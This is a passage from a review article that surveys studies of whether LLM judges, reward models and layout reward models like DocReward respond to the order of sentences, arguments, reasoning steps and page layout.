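Swapping sentences lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave by less than 0.2 points on every criterion. It lowered GPT-4's scores for overall quality by 0.21, the smallest drop for any of the 18 edits. Grammar edits lowered GPT-3.5's scores for grammaticality by 3.0 to 3.7 points, but comparing coherence scores is fairer because the judge, question and scale are the same. GPT-3.5 deducted 1.16 points on coherence for spelling mistakes, which have little to do with coherence, and 0.15 for sentences in the wrong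 order.

Even the 0.15-point drop may not be a response to order. Swapping sentences also lowered the scores for grammaticality and for fluency, which the prompt defined as the quality of individual sentences, by 0.17 points each. Neither score should change when whole sentences move. If GPT-3.5 had penalized the swap as a coherence problem, the coherence score should have fallen the most. Its scores did separate the criteria for spelling mistakes, which lowered grammaticality three times as much as coherence.

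Hu and colleagues tried several remedies. They told the judges to rely only on the stated criterion, had them list problems before scoring, had them check their first evaluation, and gave them the definitions of the other criteria for contrast. Some of these helped a little, but none made a generally significant difference. Changing the length of each criterion's definition hardly affected GPT-3.5's behaviour either. A user who asks for a coherence rating may therefore get something closer to a general impression, dominated by grammar and factual agreement with the source.

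Human annotators found the texts less coherent after the swaps, but they evaluated only four source texts, with four people looking at each damaged version. The annotators also saw both versions side by side and chose the better one, while the judges scored one version at a time. The annotations therefore support the claim that the coherence score should fall, but they don't show by how much.

### Longer answers with the steps out of order

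Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used longer texts and also tested pairwise judging. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to a range of prompts, then added specific types of error to them. In 71 answers it added errors in chronology or logical flow, and in 91 it added errors of "coherence", a label that could also cover irrelevant or contradictory sentences. Students checked every edit and kept it only if they thought the edited answer deserved a lower score. Because a model made the edits, the content isn't strictly the same in both versions.

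GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, with five prompts for scoring answers one at a time. The harmless edits in the table are mostly paraphrases and come from the whole benchmark, which also covers factual questions and mathematics.

| Prompt | Score changed after harmless edits | Score lowered after chronology errors | Score lowered after coherence errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 17% | 10% | 86% |
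| Explanation and score | 29% | 25% | 90% |
| With a scoring rubric | 4% | 0% | 52% |
| With a named criterion | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| With both | 3% | 0% | 49% |

With all five prompts, harmless edits changed the score more often than chronology errors lowered it. The sum of invariance and sensitivity minus one, $S + R - 1$, is slightly negative for each prompt, between −0.07 and −0.03, which is no better than a judge that flips a coin or always gives the same score. For coherence errors, it is between 0.46 and 0.69. The comparison is rough because a paraphrase changes far more words than a reordering does, but it gives no evidence that the judge responded to chronology.

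Adding a rubric made the judge steadier and less sensitive to both kinds of error. This may be partly because the rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, so a modest fault could easily leave the score unchanged. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to five points, detection improved slightly across the benchmark.

The judge's explanations suggest that it usually failed to notice the chronology errors, rather than noticing and forgiving them. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged on 53 of the 71 damaged answers. Its explanation mentioned a mistake in only 3 of those 53, according to another model that read the explanations. But an explanation isn't a complete record of what a model has computed, and probes of its internal activations can lead to a different conclusion.

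Other judges were no better with the same prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its score for 18 of the 71 answers, Claude 3 Opus for 6 of 70, and Llama 3 70B for 1 of 61.

Showing the judge both versions at once didn't help. With five pairwise prompts, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the original in both positions in 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2 of the 71 pairs. It usually declared a tie, and most of its other verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two answers. It never preferred the damaged version in both positions. When the damaged version had coherence errors, it chose the original in 76–92% of pairs, so the pairwise format was not the problem.

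An explicit request from the user for a particular order did not help either. GPT-4-Turbo had broken the requested order in 49 further answers. With the pairwise prompts, the judge caught between 0 and 5 of these errors. When scoring answers one at a time, it caught 20 with the explanation prompt and at most 5 with the others.

In a final setup, the judge saw the undamaged answer, labelled as the reference, and scored the damaged one out of 10. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 47 of the 71 answers with chronology errors and to 39 of the 49 with broken sequences. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 3 answers with chronology errors, but it was strict with everything and gave full marks to just 13% of the harmless edits.

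All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and models have become much better since then, so the figures can't be used as estimates for current ones. None of these studies tested a reward model trained on preferences.

### Could a small penalty be correct?

A defender of the judges could reply that moving a sentence often does little harm, particularly in a short text. In one three-sentence summary from Hu and colleagues' study, Josh wants a tablet and can't choose a brand, Brian recommends something other than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it. The damaged version starts with the phone call and ends with Josh's wish for a tablet. The new order is awkward, and the word "it" has nothing to refer to at first, but readers wouldn't be confused for long. Descriptions of data tables, which made up 300 of the 1,000 texts, often list separate facts that could come in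 almost any order.

Even a perfect judge could lower scores by only 0.15 on average, if swapping sentences harmed just 15% of the texts and each of those deserved to lose one point. The comparison with spelling is also not entirely fair, because the spelling edit in the example about Josh misspells five words in only three sentences. When Doddapaneni and colleagues put grammatical errors into longer answers, GPT-4-Turbo failed to lower its score in 57–84% of cases, depending on the prompt. How much a judge lowers its score for bad grammar clearly depends on how badly the researchers damage the text, and the same must be true of bad order.

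This reply may partly explain the size of the penalty in short texts, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 lowered grammaticality scores as much as coherence scores. A perfect judge would have lowered the coherence scores of the 15% of texts that became less coherent and left their grammaticality scores unchanged.

It also works less well for longer texts. The essays on four of the exam questions averaged between 12 and 35 sentences, and randomly shuffling that many sentences will almost never produce a good order. Essays on the other four were only 4 to 8 sentences long, so some of those may still have been in a good order after shuffling. The human scorers in Kabra and colleagues' survey lowered their scores by about a quarter on average. Singla and colleagues measured changes of only 2–10% in graders, some up and some down.

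In the study of longer answers, people agreed that each chronology error deserved a penalty, but they had software that highlighted the differences between the two versions and GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of the error it had introduced. A person reading the damaged answer without this help might have missed some of the errors too. To find how large the penalty should be, researchers would need people to score answers on the same scale as the judge, with each person reading only one version. The essay survey came closest, but its participants saw both versions.

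### Why agreement with human ratings isn't enough

Most evidence in favour of automatic judges comes from tests in which the texts differ in content as well as in grammar, length and organization. Researchers collect texts by various writers or systems, ask people to rate them, and measure how closely the judge's ratings match the human ratings.

Judges can agree fairly well with human ratings while ignoring order. On SummEval, a standard collection of summaries with human ratings, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between GPT-3.5's coherence ratings and those of people, higher than its correlations for fluency, relevance or consistency. GPT-4's correlation for coherence was 0.57. The three essay graders in Singla and colleagues' study also agreed well with human scorers, scoring 0.74 to 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

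A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that people's coherence ratings are an equal mix of content quality and organization, that both vary by the same amount, and that the correlation between them across texts is $r$. A judge that rates content and ignores organization will then have a correlation with the human ratings of

$$\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+2r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

The judge's correlation is 0.87 with $r = 0.5$, and still 0.71 with $r = 0$. If people rated only organization, it would be $r$. A judge with no sensitivity to organization could therefore well have a correlation of 0.58.

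On SummEval, GPT-3.5's ratings on the four criteria mostly correlated more strongly with one another than the human ratings did, which suggests that one overall impression may have influenced all four. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4. It seemed worse there, although GPT-4 agreed with people better on average.

The same weakness affects any benchmark that reports a separate score for structure but compares texts with different content. High agreement with human ratings on such a benchmark means the judge can rank those particular texts roughly correctly, even if it relies on something other than structure, but it doesn't make the judge a safe source of rewards for training. Benchmark makers could test for sensitivity to order with little extra work by adding a copy of each text with its paragraphs rearranged and asking people to rate those copies too.

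## Do judges respond to the order of arguments and reasoning steps?

Order matters more in arguments and calculations than in short summaries, where moving a sentence often does little harm. A reply makes no sense before the objection it answers, and a step can't use a number that hasn't been calculated yet. If judges respond to order anywhere, they should do so here, but most of the relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions.

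### Reversing the two sides of a legal case

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models as legal decision-makers. It used 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model judges (some of them the same model at different reasoning settings) then read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and named the party that should win.

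To test the effect of order, the researchers reran all the trials between GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, and GPT-4o, the least persuasive, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This pairing makes the test easier to pass, since a judge that recognizes the stronger argument is more likely to choose it in both orders. Even so, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

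Some of these changes come from a steady preference for the first or the second party. The paper reports eight judges with such a preference, but its table supports only seven. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had no overall preference, choosing the first party 51% of the time. In most trials it chose the same position before and after the reversal, sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

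A verdict can also change by chance when the order stays the same. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave each judge the facts and the question without any arguments, and recorded how often it returned its most common answer for the case. This rate ranged from 71% to 97%. They conclude that in almost every case, reversing the order changed far more verdicts than this chance variation would.

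That comparison slightly overstates the effect of order. A reversal is a disagreement between two runs, and either run can depart from the judge's usual answer. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability $c$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$, which is nearly twice $1-c$ when $c$ is high. When $c$ is an average over many cases, the expected disagreement is between $1-c$ and $2c(1-c)$, depending on whether a few close cases cause most of the variation. Here are the resulting ranges for four of the judges.

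| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Expected from chance variation alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 8–15% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

By this measure, 15 of the 20 judges changed their verdicts more often than chance variation would explain. The other five, including Gemini at both settings, may not have responded to order. The baseline isn't ideal, because two persuasive arguments might make a close case closer and the verdict less stable. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order would have been a better baseline.

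Order affected most of these judges, but they were asked to name a party, not to compare the arrangements. Both arrangements contained the same two arguments in full, and neither deserved a lower mark. The reversal is therefore a control edit, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same, between 42% and 89%, measures invariance but not sensitivity. The result is closer to position bias, like that in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), where models picked the more persuasive of two messages 78–85% of the time when it came second and 31–38% when it came first.

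### Reordering a whole debate

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) reordered longer chains of argument. They gave models a debate as a numbered list of arguments, without saying which argument answered which, and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. They compared each ranking with one from a formula called QuAD. In QuAD, every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower, with strong attackers lowering it more than weak ones. The formula uses only the links between arguments, so its ranking stays the same however the debate is ordered.

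The researchers then put each debate into five random orders consistent with those links and tested one model, Llama 3 70B, with six prompts on two collections of debates. The model's agreement with the formula fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of prompt and collection. On debates from the website DebatePedia, which had 13 arguments on average, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 with the best prompt, which contained three example debates with worked reasoning. With three examples and no worked reasoning, it fell from 0.29 to 0.01. The results varied considerably between random orders, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

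This looks like more than position bias. A reply usually comes soon after the argument it answers, and the model probably used that proximity to identify the links between arguments. Reordering the debate removed that clue. Order therefore affected how well the model interpreted the debate, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have rated the new order as badly organized, because a judge can misinterpret a confusing text without giving it a lower score.

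### Signposting the contributions of a paper

A scientific paper can list its contributions or let them emerge from the narrative. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Two language models rewrote every paper in two opposite directions along each of six dimensions, while trying to preserve the science. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers under a standard and a strict prompt. The table gives the average change in the overall rating, on a scale that goes up to 10.

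| What the rewrite changed | One direction | Opposite direction | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broader or narrower framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: signposted or woven into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
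| Vocabulary and syntax: complex or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Signposting the contributions raised ratings slightly, but so did weaving them into the narrative. Subtracting one change from the other removes a rewriting bonus like the one Reber and colleagues found, if the bonus is equal in both directions. It also avoids a problem that noisy first ratings can cause. Li and colleagues found that papers with low first ratings tended to gain from rewriting and papers with high ones tended to lose. Noisy ratings would produce this pattern even if the rewrites had no effect, because an unusually low first rating is likely to be followed by a higher one.

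The difference for contributions is about a quarter of the difference for evidence, and it varies from 0.02 to 0.20 depending on the rewriting model and the review prompt. The average difference was slightly larger under the strict prompt (0.18) than under the standard prompt (0.11), even though the strict prompt included an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the reviewer's scientific assessment.

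This is weak evidence of how sensitive reviewers are to organization, because the rewriting models could change wording, captions and tables as well as structure, and signposting usually adds sentences. Reviewers were also rating scientific merit, so a small effect is arguably appropriate. It is more worrying that they responded much more to how boldly a paper described its novelty and evidence, which shouldn't affect its merit either.

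### The essay test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have reordered the arguments in a persuasive essay and asked judges which version is better. The researchers who shuffled school essays came close, but they moved individual sentences rather than whole arguments.

Suttle and Lillis recorded which type of argument opened and closed each advocate's submission. Submissions that opened with a precedent won more often than those that opened with the wording of a law. But as Suttle and Lillis point out, an advocate can open with a precedent only if one exists, and a side with a good precedent probably has a stronger case. Only an experiment that puts the same argument in different positions could separate the effect of its position from the effect of its strength.

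Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to build. It could use an invented essay in favour of closing a high street to cars. The essay starts with the shopkeepers' fear of losing trade, followed by the reply that takings held steady during a trial closure, and then the argument that the closure would give the town cleaner air and faster buses.

- The control version swaps the paragraphs on air and buses, which don't depend on each other.
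- The damaged version leaves the shopkeepers' fear at the start and moves the answer to the end, after air and buses, so that the objection stands unanswered for most of the essay.

An editor would first remove stray connectives and pronouns from all three versions. Judges would score each version alone and compare the versions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Separate questions would ask about organization and the quality of the arguments. A competent judge should give the damaged version a lower organization score and lower no other score.

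Collecting the human ratings would need more care. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Those arguments differed in content as well as order, so essays that differ only in order could easily be even harder to compare. The test would need several readers per essay, each seeing one version, and would have to drop any damaged version that readers didn't rate lower.

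### Steps in a calculation

The order of reasoning steps can be objectively wrong, so there is less need to poll readers about it. Here is an invented solution to 2x + 3 = 11.

> (1) Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 2x = 8. (2) Halving both sides gives x = 4. (3) Checking, 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

In the order 3, 2, 1, the check comes before the answer has been found, and the next step halves an equation that hasn't appeared yet. Every equation is still true, and x is still 4.

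Models often write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers score these chains with two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Both usually learn from labels of right and wrong, unlike the reward models discussed so far, which learn from preferences. Their scores estimate the probability that the work is correct.

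Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested what reward models rely on by removing or changing parts of their input. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, or the last half, and in another condition they removed all the steps and left only the final answer. They also changed the numbers in the question and paired each solution with the wrong question ("question shuffling"). Removing the question changed the scores least, while leaving only the final answer changed them a great deal.

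They then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, for two of their set-ups.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B solutions, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B solutions, best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
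| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Solution paired with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models respond to whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. The first column fits this, but selection gained only 2.1 points there even with the full input, so there was little gain to lose. In the second column, selection gained 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3 points, as much as removing the first half of the solution did. Pairing solutions with the wrong question eliminated the gain, as it would for a good judge of correctness, since none of the solutions answers the question it is paired with. The Llama results therefore suggest that the reward model did use the question.

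The bigger limitation for studying organization is that nobody reordered any steps. Cutting a solution in half removes content, so even a judge that ignored order would detect the missing half.

### Reordering steps without breaking them

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) reordered solution steps only in ways meant to keep the reasoning valid, so that no step came before one it depended on. Half of the original solutions contained a planted error. The researchers measured how well each model's scores correlated with correctness before and after the reordering, which should not have changed the correlation.

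For the process reward model Math-Shepherd, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.23, and about a third of the solutions gained more than 10% in score. For Skywork's model, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.30. It fell much less for Qwen's model (0.43 to 0.40) and for an ordinary LLM judge, Llama 3 8B (0.34 to 0.33).

Part of the reason may be that process reward models score each step in light of the steps before it, and the score for the whole solution is often the average. Moving one step changes what comes before several others, so their scores can change even though their wording hasn't. Shihab and colleagues describe these changes as random noise unrelated to correctness. Their plot of Math-Shepherd's scores doesn't quite fit that description, because the scores of faulty solutions rose while those of correct ones mostly stayed the same. The reordering seems to have made errors harder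 to catch.

Some of the drop may also be justified. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and found that 11% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. The unchecked solutions probably include similar failures. But most of the reordered solutions still made sense, so the two models with the largest drops are too sensitive to order, much like the judges in the legal study.

### Steps that don't follow and steps that are missing

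When a solution is badly ordered, some steps don't follow from what came before. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice such steps. The researchers took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version. In the first task, the judge saw the solution up to that step and said whether the step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. The researchers repeated both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

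| Judge | Single step: caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: flagged | Whole solution: false alarms | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

The catch rate minus the false alarm rate equals $S + R - 1$. The judges did well on single steps, where this difference is between 0.65 and 0.82. On whole solutions it falls to between 0.34 and 0.54, mainly because the judges reported errors in 40–55% of the flawless solutions.

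Even the single-step results probably overstate how well these judges would spot bad ordering. The replaced steps usually contained something false, such as a wrong number or a flipped sign, which a judge can catch by checking the algebra. In a reordered solution, every step is true, and the only fault is that some steps come too early or too late. The illogical steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, which is consistent with this explanation.

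Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The heaviest deletion removes six steps from a solution of median length, which is 13 steps. After that deletion, the average ratings were 2.9 for o4-mini, 3.0 for GPT-4.1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The reference rating was 2.2, but it isn't a human standard. It came from GPT-4.1 with access to the original solution and a list of the missing steps, so it shows that GPT-4.1 gave lower ratings when told what was missing.

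A judge that overlooks a missing step may well overlook one that comes too late, since in both cases the step is absent where the reader needs it. This is an inference, though, and a judge could do better on reordered solutions than on incomplete ones, because the step is still there to find.

### Why a judge of correctness might ignore order

Judges that ignore the order of steps may do so because they don't need it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three language models solve problems in mathematics, science and programming, then shuffled the lines of each chain of thought. They gave each shuffled chain back to the model that wrote it and made the model answer at once, so that it had no room to work the problem out again.

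On mathematics, shuffling changed accuracy by one point or less. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 88.7% to 89.7%. On science questions, two models were unaffected and the third lost 2.5 points. On programming, the three models lost 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points, although the abstract puts the loss below half a point everywhere. A chain of thought about a program may contain code whose lines have to stay in sequence.

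Copying the answer from wherever it landed explains part of the result. One chain printed in the paper states its answer, 70, seven times. When the researchers hid every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on mathematics fell from 91% to 73%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71%, so the model could apparently rebuild many answers from intermediate results in any order.

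Order did matter when the model had less information. With the question removed and every letter masked, leaving mostly numbers and symbols, GPT-OSS-120B got 93% right when the lines were in order and 54% when they were shuffled. The model can therefore use the order of the lines, but the words and the question normally supply the same information, so shuffling alone has little effect.

The position of the final answer can matter more than the order of everything else. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that corrupting the end of a reasoning chain, where the answer was stated, had about seven times the effect of corrupting the middle. The paper warns that process reward models may likewise reward steps for agreeing with the stated answer, regardless of how much they contribute to it. A test that reorders steps should therefore keep the final answer in the same place. Otherwise, it may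 measure the effect of moving the answer.

If a model can find the answer in a shuffled solution, training a reward model on correctness gives it little signal about order. The solutions in its training data are normally in the order a model wrote them, so the labels provide no information about bad orders. Adding shuffled copies with the same labels would train the reward model to ignore order, since a right answer stays right after shuffling. *CRoS* (2026) instead encourages dependence on order when training a model to reason, by rewarding reasoning chains whose answer becomes less likely after their steps are reordered.

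However, finding an answer is easier than checking one. A judge that checks each step against the earlier ones would reach "halving both sides gives x = 4" before seeing the equation to halve, and would have to look ahead for it. Mittal and Arike's 450 approved solutions would make a good test of whether judges check steps this way. Researchers could keep every step and the final answer line, move one step ahead of something it depends on, and ask the judges separately whether the answer is right and whether each step follows from the ones before it. The move should change only the second verdict.

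## Can judges compare two layouts of the same text?

Content is easier to hold fixed when only the layout changes, because widening a margin can't alter what a sentence claims the way moving the sentence can. The judge needs an image of the page, so the experiments on layout mostly use vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

DocReward is the largest of these experiments and the only one that trained a reward model on tens of thousands of documents with near-identical text. It shows that a model can learn to rank such documents roughly as people do, but it is less certain which features the model learned to use.

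### How the document pairs came about

Liu and colleagues started with human-made Word files from two collections of government documents and a crawl of the web. They dropped files of more than 20 pages, had GPT-5 rate the structure and style of the rest from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored above 8. They then stripped the formatting and gave the plain text to language-model agents. Each agent had to work out which lines were headings, list items or paragraphs, and write a program that produced a new Word file. They instructed each agent to keep every word in the original order. For some of the new files, another agent compared the file with the human original, listed the five most important differences and revised the program to reduce them.

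A new file stayed in the collection only if its length was within 20 words of the original's and its ROUGE-L score was above 0.95. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score falls when words go missing or paragraphs move. The resulting collection has 69,137 documents, averaging 3.2 pages, in 117,108 pairs.

When a pair included the human original, the original always won. When agents had made both files, a commercial language model picked the winner, using the original as a reference. On a sample of 120 pairs, its choices matched those of human experts 92.5% of the time.

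Liu and colleagues built the reward model, DocReward, from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. They added a final layer that outputs a single score and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. DocReward takes only page images as input. When they also supplied the text and its coordinates on the page, the larger model's accuracy on part of the test set fell from 87.9% to 84.4%.

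### Accuracy against human rankings

For the test, three doctoral students ranked groups of documents with the same text, which gave 1,443 pairs. The documents were of six kinds: human originals, files by agents running on four different models, and files that a GPT-5 agent had refined. The annotators agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.834 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If each answer is equally common, this means two annotators agreed on about 92% of pairs.

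| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Pointwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| DocReward-3B | – | 80.6% |
| DocReward-7B | – | 82.3% |

The 14.6-point lead over GPT-5 reported in the abstract is measured against GPT-5's pointwise result. Against its pairwise result, the lead is 13.4 points. Accuracy also depends on document type. DocReward-7B agreed with the annotators on 89% of pairs of government documents but only 67% of pairs of scientific documents. On the scientific pairs, GPT-5's accuracy was 57% pairwise and 49% pointwise.

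If the 1,443 pairs were independent, a 95% interval for DocReward-7B would be

$$0.823 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.823 \times 0.177}{1443}} = 0.823 \pm 0.020,$$

or about 80% to 84%. That is too narrow, because the pairs share documents. A group of six documents gives 15 pairs, and each document is in five of them, so one badly misjudged document can produce five errors. If every group had six documents, the test would contain only about 96 groups. In the worst case, where a judge gets either all or none of a group's pairs right, the margin would be 7.6 points instead of 2. The true margin is somewhere in between, and GPT-5's results are outside even the wide interval.

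### Ties in the pointwise results

A judge that guesses should get 50%, yet Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 33.5% when it scored documents one at a time. With this many pairs, chance can't explain the gap. The more likely explanation is that the model often gave both documents the same rating and the researchers counted ties as errors, though the model may really favor worse documents. The paper gives no rule for ties. A judge that tied on a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 33%, and ties on 8% of pairs would be enough to explain the 7B version's 46.0%. Answers without a usable score would have the same effect.

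DocReward outputs a number with many decimal places, so it almost never ties. This makes the pointwise comparison unfair to the prompted models, which tend to give round ratings. The size of the effect on GPT-5 is unknown, but if GPT-5 had tied on 10% of pairs, giving half credit for those ties would raise its accuracy only from 67.7% to 72.7%.

The pairwise comparisons avoid the problem by forcing a choice, but they introduce position bias. In an earlier version of the paper, with 473 test pairs in random order, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second document 60% of the time, GPT-4o 57% and GPT-5 49%. Even so, GPT-5's 68.9% is probably the best single estimate of what a prompted 2025 model could do on this test.

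### New domains, new languages and downstream use

On documents from domains that Liu and colleagues kept out of the training data, DocReward-7B scored 77.5% and GPT-5 scored 68.4%. They also tested both models on documents in other languages, although DocReward had trained on English. DocReward scored 78.8% in French, 88.8% in Spanish and 66.3% in Russian, compared with 57.5%, 76.3% and 47.5% for GPT-5. Allowing for rounding, the six language scores are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 pairs per language and margins of error of roughly 7 to 11 points.

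The researchers also used DocReward for best-of-N selection. A GPT-5 agent laid out each text eight times, and DocReward, GPT-5 and a random picker each chose one version. An annotator then compared the choices.

| Who chose the document | Won | Tied | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocReward | 60.8% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| Random picker | 24.6% | 9.2% | 66.2% |

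Each row covers 130 comparisons with the other two pickers. GPT-5 did better than the random picker but lost slightly more often than it won, because it was also compared with DocReward.

The last experiment used DocReward as a reward in reinforcement learning. The total reward for a generated document was

$$R = \text{ROUGE} + \alpha \, I \, \sigma(\text{DocReward}),$$

where ROUGE measures how much of the input text survives, $\alpha$ is a weight, set to 1, and $I$ is 1 if the text score is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A document that loses much of its text therefore gets no credit for looking good. The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-Coder and, with a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, to GPT-4o. The text reward alone made both models much more likely to produce a working file. Adding DocReward improved the success rate further, as well as the text overlap and the ranking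 by human annotators.

### Did it learn layout or authorship?

In DocReward's training data, no human-made file was ranked below a machine-made one. Even the labels for pairs of machine-made files depended on a comparison with the human original. DocReward could therefore have learned to distinguish human-made files from machine-made ones, which would raise its score on the test.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit for how far that could go. In a full group of six, 5 of the 15 pairs include the human original. Suppose the annotators always ranked the original first. A judge that recognized human-made files perfectly and guessed on everything else would then be right on

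$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 67\%$$

of pairs, about the same as GPT-5. To reach 82.3%, DocReward would also have to be right on about 73% of the pairs in which both files came from machines. Some of this could come from recognizing which model made which file, if one model's documents usually beat another's.

The best-of-N experiment is better evidence because the same GPT-5 agent made all eight candidates, so DocReward's choices couldn't be based on who made them. People still preferred those choices, so DocReward must have learned something about layout itself, at least for documents by that agent.

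It is unclear how much of the 82.3% comes from authorship, because the published results are broken down by domain, not by who made the files. The annotators also saw the human original, marked as a reference, which may have led them to rank it higher, although their guidelines warned that it wasn't always the best. A direct test would use badly laid out files made by people. The GPT-5 filter removed most of those, so DocReward had few examples from which to learn that a human-made file can be bad.

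### How much of organization does it cover?

Liu and colleagues count logical organization as part of structure, but it can barely vary in their data. The agents were told to keep the text in sequence, and the ROUGE-L filter would have rejected most files with reordered paragraphs.

Each line's status varies as well as its appearance. An agent may mistakenly turn a heading into body text, put a whole paragraph in heading style, or nest one part inside another. The annotation guidelines penalize the first two. In terms of the kettle answer, DocReward's data cover layout, some of the hierarchy, and grouping only as far as headings and breaks affect it. They don't cover order.

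The paper's example is a form in three versions. The version with uneven spacing and misaligned fields scored 1.21. Another, with a heading too small to stand out and no borders around the boxes, scored 2.11, and a clear version with larger headings scored 5.34. A reader could find all of these faults without understanding the form's text.

DocReward may not be able to read much of the text. The researchers limited its input to 300,000 pixels. If that limit applies to each page, an A4 page shrinks to about 460 by 650 pixels, and the lowercase letters of ordinary body text are around four pixels high. DocReward also did better without a text input, which suggests that it relies on appearance. Maps of its attention also suggest this, because they show it concentrated on headings, numbering, bullets, table grids and page corners, though attention to an element doesn't prove that it affects the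 score.

Swapping the two headings of the kettle answer would leave the page looking almost the same. DocReward would probably score both versions similarly, but its test contains no such swaps.

The gap between DocReward and GPT-5 is good evidence that training on matched pairs works, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't distinguish two layouts. Before this training, DocReward-7B's base model scored 46.0% pointwise and 56.1% pairwise. DocReward was trained on over a hundred thousand labelled examples, many by the same agents whose files appear in the test, while GPT-5 had only a list of criteria in its prompt. GPT-5 did have one advantage, since it had already rated every human original in the test above 8. A few ranked examples in its prompt might have closed some of the gap.

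### Damaging one property of a web page

The authorship problem disappears if both versions come from the same page and a program damages one of them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with web pages in *AUV-Bench*. They worked with professional designers to write 13 rules for damaging a page's typography, spacing, colour, consistency of style, or layout and reading flow. A program applied the rules to a few elements in the page's source code without changing the content. The researchers kept a damaged page only if the intended faults were visible and nothing else had changed, which left 660 cases with 1,209 faults, some mild and some severe.

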